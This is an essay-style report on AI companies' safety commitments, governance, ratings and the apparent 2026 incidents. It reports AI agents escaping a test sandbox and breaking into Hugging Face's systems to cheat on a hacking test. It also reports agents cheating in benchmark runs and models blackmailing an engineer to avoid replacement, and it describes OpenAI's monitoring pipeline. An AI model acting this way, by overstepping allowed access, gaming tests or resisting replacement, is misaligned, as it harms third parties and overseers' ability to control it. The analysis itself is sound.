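Companies also write risk disclosures with lawsuits in mind. Anthropic tells investors that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", so its lawyers had reason to prefer bland wording. But shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk the company failed to mention, which encourages companies to list nearly every risk. A long list is therefore weak evidence of which dangers managers think are likely.

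The State of AI, a news site, argues that for years Anthropic could talk about extinction with little consequence, and that doing so even helped set it apart from its competitors. But the company is legally responsible for what it says in a prospectus, so even a mild statement there is a more serious commitment than a vivid one in an essay. The statement still commits Anthropic only to the claim that the danger exists, not to spending money on reducing it.

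### Investors bought the shares anyway

The sale went ahead despite the warnings and the public statement against Anthropic's safety branding that the Center for AI Safety had promoted in the weeks before. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) later announced that investors had bought 1,127 million shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The shares sold include 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

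Anthropic's IPO was the largest in history. Its shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the price fell to just over $97 by the close, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

Investors clearly wanted shares in Anthropic, but this doesn't show that they were paying for its safety. Testing that would require a similar company with a worse safety record that sold shares at about the same time, and there wasn't one. The investors and analysts Fried quotes talked about growth, margins and the cost of computing. Traders were also paying attention to growth: by Mowshowitz's reading, the value of Anthropic implied by prediction markets fell by about 4% when the third-quarter revenue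 figure came out.

In a scorecard from before the filing, the financial research firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance 8.0, with a likely range of 5.5 to 8.5 once the details were known. The score had more room to fall than to rise, so investors using the scorecard would have had more reason to fear news about who controlled the company than to welcome it.

In September, Amodei called for slower development of AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk later backed the idea, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had public shareholders at the time, so share prices can't show directly how investors reacted to Amodei's call. The November sale suggests that his position did Anthropic no lasting harm with investors. But they may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, or noticed that Anthropic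 had no plan to slow down by itself.

### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026. In an interview on 12 September, Altman said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Altman says OpenAI's IPO 'won't happen this year'*). He told Fortune that OpenAI had a lot to do first, including working out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that the state of the markets wasn't the reason.

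However, OpenAI had been considering a delay well before September. Dina (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. News of the possible delay hurt the shares of banks and of SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI. OpenAI's finances gave it another reason to wait. Tech Brew puts the company's second-quarter loss at $12.3 billion, up from $9.3 billion in the first quarter, while Anthropic was overtaking it in revenue.

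Safety may still have been part of the decision. OpenAI had paused some training of its unreleased Astra models, and a company that wants to be able to pause again might prefer not to explain each pause to public shareholders. But a later IPO would be a safety investment only if OpenAI gave up money it could have raised in order to keep the freedom to slow down, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

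### Do investors leave a company any choice?

Some people who study AI policy argue that investors force every leading company to maximize profit, whatever its founders want. Building the best models takes more computing power than any young company can pay for from its own earnings, so these companies depend on investors and on the large technology companies that supply the chips. These backers expect a return, and if a company held back a profitable model to protect the public, they could move their money and chips to a less scrupulous rival. The cautious company would then fall behind, and only companies that maximize profit would remain in the lead.

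On this view, a special corporate structure survives only until it interferes with profit. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired CEO Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered jobs to him and to the staff who threatened to follow him. Within days, he returned as CEO and most of the board left.

Anthropic is under financial pressure not to let its models fall behind. Rijo reports that the company has agreed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. This equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Many of these contracts require minimum payments even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, while many of its customers can leave at any time.

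Anthropic's political record also partly fits the argument. Lansing points out that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but endorsed the weaker SB 53. A company that cared only about profit would do much the same, supporting rules it found acceptable, but so might a careful company that thought the first bill was badly written.

The main reply is that investors can't simply outvote the people who run Anthropic. The prospectus divides control among several classes of shares:

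| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, with legal exceptions | Yes |
| F | A company run by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

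The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the chip and cloud companies that bought shares privately in November got no ordinary votes. So if the founders and the trust agreed to delay a model, shareholders couldn't vote them out.

Anthropic might not use that freedom for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The structure lets the founders follow their own judgment instead of shareholders' wishes, which helps the public only if that judgment is good.

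Votes also can't make anyone lend Anthropic money or sell it chips. Its cash gives it some independence. It had more than $130 billion in June, according to Fried, and raised almost $118 billion more in November before fees. The November money alone would cover only about 13% of its spending commitments, but it should let the company survive a few months' delay to a model.

Some of Anthropic's spending is hard to explain by profit-seeking alone. Its third-quarter accounts include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without them, its operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. The charges are about five times the earlier rough estimate of $400 million for a quarter's computing power for safety research. The program may partly serve Anthropic's own interests by helping it recruit staff, but shareholders knew about it when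 they invested, and they would probably have tolerated a larger safety budget too.

The argument about investors is therefore right about the direction of the pressure but overstates its effect. Investors and suppliers can make it very expensive for a company to stop competing. They have much less power to prevent a successful company from raising the share of its research computing used for safety from 6% to 10%, particularly if its founders control the vote.

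### Researchers who choose an employer for its safety

Investing in safety could also help a company attract and keep staff. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. The State of AI reports that a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. After becoming a whistleblower, he told the Wall Street Journal that the work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. Amodei publicly backed what Coxon said, according to Lansing.

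Pressure from employees is more promising than pressure from customers in one respect, because employees can see whether safety researchers get the computing power they ask for and customers can't. A company that recruits people by promising to be careful also hires the people most likely to object publicly if it breaks that promise.

But one researcher's story doesn't show how many others choose the same way, or whether they would accept lower pay to work somewhere safer. Researchers also care about money, interesting problems and access to chips, and a leading company can offer all of those without being careful about safety. The IPO may have complicated their motives further, because employees who can sell their shares can more easily afford to resign, while those who keep them have a stake in the company's growth.

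## Do AI companies keep safety promises that outsiders track?

A public promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to, so whether AI companies keep their promises is a good test of whether tracking changes what they do. So far, they have usually kept promises to publish something, though sometimes late. They have tended to shrink or drop promises that would require a lot of computing power or time. OpenAI fell far short of the industry's best-known promise about safety spending, and employees were able to reveal this because they could see who got the chips.

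### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

The promise was smaller than it sounded. "To date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it wouldn't grow as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, for example, that amount would be less than 1% of its compute three years later. The timing was also vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person who knew the team's work and said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year.

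According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team received about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI could still argue that it hasn't broken the promise, since the promise's four-year period ends in July 2027 and the announcement said many teams would contribute.

The shortfall became public in May 2024 because employees left. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. Days later, Kahn cited half a dozen sources who said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticized it.

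The publicity changed those agreements, but it is much less clear whether it changed the use of compute. In a letter that summer, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was using. OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It doesn't appear to have published a figure since. Without yearly figures and an auditor, neither the senators nor the press could establish whether OpenAI was on track to keep its promise.

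### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the industry's first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of conditional commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it couldn't do so in time.

The policy seems to have done some good. Anthropic turned on stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous requests. That is the company's own assessment, but the filters exist and cost money to run. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's announcement.

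On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its main reason was that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead. It also found that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

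Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It replaced the pause with a published list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company went ahead. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious" but doesn't treat them as binding. It also promised to try to match a rival's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same.

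Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on how firm the old promise was. An earlier version of its policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly but concludes that it broke promises people had relied on. That seems fair, since a company can't easily gain trust by making a firm promise and later rely on an exception to it.

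Other specialists were more sympathetic. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed a draft and thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing danger weren't keeping up with AI capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, mainly because they thought the risk reports and published goals would make Anthropic more open and help make up for the lost promise. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its new safety goals. The new policy makes no promise about safety investment.

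Customers don't seem to have cared. People rushed to download Claude only days later, during the Pentagon dispute, and most of them had probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The new promises are easier to keep. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 to build an internal system at least as good at getting past the company's weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to try. In October 2026, it reported success in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The work is substantial, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

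Anthropic has also delayed a model though no promise required it. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next model for six weeks and move more than 100 staff to safety, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Six weeks is short compared with the open-ended pause the old policy implied, but the delay is a larger sacrifice than any the policy had visibly forced on the company.

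### Late system cards

Publishing a system card is a small burden compared with a pause, so companies have less reason to break a promise to do it. In 2025, two companies were late to publish one anyway.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labeled experimental, on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Reporters and policy researchers complained within days. About three weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page card that critics called too thin to be useful. It published a fuller report at the end of April. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking an international safety promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

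xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly within about a week. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, along with the final version of a safety framework that it had promised for May.

Both companies eventually published information about their safety tests, but the complaints may not have been the reason. Google might have published its model card at the same time without them, and nobody outside xAI knows what prompted the company to act. Neither company withdrew its model in the meantime, so customers used both for weeks before outsiders could read about the safety tests. The complaints against xAI came largely from its competitors' employees, who understood the subject but were easy to dismiss as rivals.

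### How the raters score companies

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts decided how much each of the 37 indicators counted.

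| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |

The three leaders' scores improved until the end of 2025 but show no sign of progress in 2026. The indicators changed between editions, so a difference of a few hundredths means nothing. The experts complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as voluntary safety rules eroding before governments had replaced them.

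SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only how companies manage risk, based mainly on their safety frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from their training data to how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025, partly because the researchers had made some questions harder and added companies. But Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, partly because the company had become less open.

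All three ratings depend mostly on documents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, instead tests the models, and in December 2026 it put the results in a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 tests. One measures how often AI agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Another measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

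Company safety grades and tests of individual models can disagree. Anthropic comes first in the Future of Life Institute's index, but its Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A company's grade can also hide large differences between its products. Google DeepMind has a C, yet its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the worst result reported by InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how a particular model behaves in use.

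### Have the ratings changed anything?

In IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*, Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said he hoped companies would respond to the first index as universities do to published rankings. He also hoped bad grades would help safety researchers win arguments with their colleagues, and said the purpose was "not to shame anybody."

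No leading AI company appears to have publicly said that it changed a safety practice because of a rating. The ratings may still have had an effect, since companies may not want to admit that a critic influenced them.

Public scrutiny has its clearest effect on disclosure. Before the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, its researchers asked 14 developers to report on their own practices. On average, each developer released information for the first time on about 17 of the 100 questions. These disclosures are good evidence that scrutiny influenced the companies, since they came directly after the request. The Future of Life Institute also got five leading companies to answer its survey in late 2025, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called a first.

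Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the 2026 index after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but it is less clear that outside scrutiny was the reason, because new laws were about to require one anyway. Anthropic's record is evidence against the raters' influence. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024, after Anthropic made some thresholds in its safety policy vaguer, but the company later loosened the policy much further.

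### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House, and nine more joined later. The promises included letting outsiders test their models, protecting the models from theft and reporting publicly on the models' limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

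A zero on a security promise means the company published nothing showing that it had kept the promise. It may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it, but a promise that nobody can check gives the public little reason to trust the company. The White House accord of September 2026 at least includes independent audits.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and a few more joined later. Twelve companies had frameworks by the end of 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

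Most of the frameworks are weak. Stelling and colleagues (2025), who work at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored 52%, so companies could improve much by adopting practices their rivals already use.

### What the law now requires

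Some of these promises are now legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. If they make an important change to their framework, they must publish the new version and the reason for the change within 30 days.

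A delay like Grok 4's would probably now be illegal for a company covered by the law. Google's delay might be harder to judge, because the law exempts releases meant mainly to evaluate the model, and a company could argue that an "experimental" release qualifies.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone won't deter a leading company, though a public finding that it had broken the law might.

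The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, under which they write a safety framework and send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Most of this material is not made public. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and the power to impose them was due to take effect in August 2026.

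These laws mostly require companies to write their own rules and then obey them. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and the dispute was over how to read an ambiguous sentence in the framework. A company that expects such disputes has good reason to promise less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties. Its more ambitious voluntary goals may therefore be harder to enforce.

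### Do ratings reward paperwork?

A company could climb the rankings by hiring good writers and publishing long reports, without making its models any safer. This concern has some merit, since ten of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index cover information sharing. Anthropic earned its best grade, a B+, in that area. In existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, it got a D+, and no company did better.

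However, Anthropic doesn't owe its first place to the information-sharing grade. With letter grades converted to numbers, its average across the six areas is 0.45 points higher than OpenAI's, and 0.42 points higher without information sharing. The objection is stronger against the index as a whole, since the experts also judge governance and safety frameworks largely from documents.

Outsiders can test the models themselves, but safety tests can also mislead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of dozens of models a single score based on ordinary capability tests, and found that results on many well-known safety tests closely followed that score. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, presumably because a model that knows more makes fewer mistakes. A company could therefore report a higher safety score after training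 a more capable model, even if it had done no safety work.

As a remedy, they proposed tests on which stronger models don't automatically do better. Some researchers have since built such tests. MASK, released in 2025, first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Stronger models were more accurate on it but not more honest.

Gray Swan's cheating results seem to depend partly on how capable the models are. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did far better than many weaker ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, with several of their less powerful models beating Google's best, so what a developer does in training evidently matters too.

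Outsiders can also check a company's paperwork on site. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on its premises. This is the most promising answer to the objection, provided the assessors can publish findings OpenAI dislikes.

### Do the most open companies get the most criticism?

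Anthropic has warned investors that regulators may treat it more harshly than less open competitors. The warning is self-interested, but a good example supports it. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. Headlines around the world reported the blackmail, nearly always naming Anthropic. A month later Anthropic gave models from several companies a similar test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed as often as Claude did, in 96% of runs. Google had avoided similar headlines because it hadn't published a test like this.

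A company that saw this happen might run fewer tests or describe them in duller terms. Companies might also become less open about broken promises. Anthropic published a long explanation of its change of policy, and the press reported that it had dropped a pledge. OpenAI had drawn far less attention in April 2025, when it added a clause to its framework that let it relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

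Raters can correct some of this by lowering the scores of companies that don't disclose information. The Future of Life Institute does this in its index, where the companies that disclose most rank at the top and Mistral, which discloses little, ranks at the bottom. Tests by outsiders help more because they don't depend on a company's willingness to publish. Gray Swan, for example, publishes a result for Grok whether or not xAI wants it to. Reporters covering cheating by AI agents can now compare 20 models, so the company that looked hardest for problems won't necessarily get the worst headline.

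Disclosure laws don't protect a company that publishes more than the legal minimum, and the most alarming findings usually come from tests that no law requires. Companies are more likely to publish those findings if critics distinguish a company that found a problem from one that never looked.

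## What changed after the AI incidents and warnings of 2026?

In the second half of 2026, the public learned that AI agents from several leading companies had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by pausing some kinds of training for weeks, and OpenAI began using much more computing power for monitoring. Most of this response came before September, when company leaders and politicians started to call for slower AI development. The September alarm led mainly to statements and a voluntary agreement, though by December it had also led to some outside inspection.

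| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10–19 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training and a new monitoring system |
| 1 September | Anthropic discloses that it also paused some training and tests |
| 8 September | An Anthropic researcher resigns publicly |
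| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower development, and rival leaders agree |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| Mid-October | Eight states sue OpenAI over harm to minors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry |
| 3 November | The United States holds midterm elections |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the break-in |
| 30 November | OpenAI's leaders propose limits on AI ability, and Anthropic delays its next model |
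| 4 December | Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replies to the proposal |

### OpenAI's August pause

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and reports that no OpenAI customer data was affected.

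In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

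OpenAI would have needed some of this pause anyway, because its agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters and any company would stop to repair that. The hold on the largest run is better evidence of a sacrifice for safety, because OpenAI was also waiting for more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either, and outsiders have only its account of what stopped and for how long.

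### What OpenAI's 20% covers

OpenAI says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated systems, which examine what the agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

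OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, as Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) correctly describes. The 20% was misdescribed as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine" in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), published a day earlier.

If the monitored work uses 30% of a company's research compute, monitoring would use another 6% of the company's research compute. That figure would be 2% if the monitored work uses only 10%, and 12% if it uses 60%. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what share of its research compute the monitored work uses, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual figure.

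OpenAI's 20% isn't comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because Anthropic counted safety research and left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, while OpenAI counted only monitoring. The monitoring also doesn't fulfil OpenAI's 2023 promise, which was also for 20%, but of all the compute the company had secured by then.

Even so, this is a new, continuing cost, and OpenAI told reporters it wouldn't bill customers for it. If that holds, the company is paying for safety out of its own margins, although it could recover the money later through higher prices.

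### Anthropic's quieter pause

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered outside systems during hacking tests. Constantin reported that in mid-August the company was still saying it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) then reported that it had already paused some work.

Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and most of that training had resumed by September. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

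The pause was a real safety investment because engineers who are fixing security can't build features to sell, though again the details come from the company. The company also waited weeks to mention the pause, so it probably wasn't trying to impress the public.

### September's statements and the White House accord

On 8 September Coxon, the researcher who had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, resigned publicly. Four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that, although the Hugging Face break-in had done little damage, he feared a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

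Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first.

His rivals quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour, Sam Altman by early afternoon and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that evening. Agreeing did not require them to change anything, since a company in a race can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still go fast until the others do.

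The accord of 29 September asked for more. According to 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), an article from a Chinese state broadcaster, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceX AI business and Nvidia signed it. They promised four layers of control:

- internal controls and monitoring to stop models from getting into systems they shouldn't
- an internal team to make sure those controls work and to fix problems
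- independent outside auditors or evaluators
- an independent committee of the board to see that the company fixes what they find

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no penalties. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers and said he would set up a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

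A summer of alarming incidents ended in an agreement that the industry was happy to sign, and investors and company founders in San Francisco were delighted. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the country as further from governing AI than it was a few years earlier. That is a fair description of federal policy, but it may be too gloomy about the country as a whole, since California now has a safety law.

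### Lawsuits and the FTC

State governments were less accommodating. California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A victory for California would make OpenAI pay for harm to a company that was not its customer in this affair. Eight attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, but their case alleged that ChatGPT had harmed minors and was unrelated to the break-in.

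The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which gives companies a reason to make their safety claims accurate, but also to make fewer of them.

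### The November elections

Before the midterms, political money moved towards AI safety. Leading the Future, a campaign fund created to discourage AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Less than three weeks before the vote, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the fund had received no new donations in the previous quarter and had spent only $28.4 million. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected.

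Funds on the other side were growing. One announced $4 million in spending. Another, which Anthropic backs, gave a further $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws who was running for Congress in San Francisco.

Leading the Future gained little from its largest disclosed effort, the $8.2 million it spent against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The fund even spent $200,000 to support a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

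The clearest effect was on what candidates were willing to say during the campaign. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. The evidence about the vote is much weaker. Hashim wrote that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation, but he favors regulation himself, and his outlet's reporting had contributed to unrest among OpenAI's staff. Candidates also campaign on many issues, so even a win for a supporter of AI safety wouldn't show that AI decided the race. Congress still hadn't passed a general AI safety law by early December, and in November Amodei was only outlining what one should contain.

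### What was in place by December

Amodei's first step was under way within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's pace on 5 November. OpenAI announced its own outside assessors, also in November.

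These visits are the most important practical change since the summer, but they have limits. Anthropic said it had redacted evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but readers can't check whether METR was right without seeing the redacted evidence.

The most ambitious measure was still only a proposal. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

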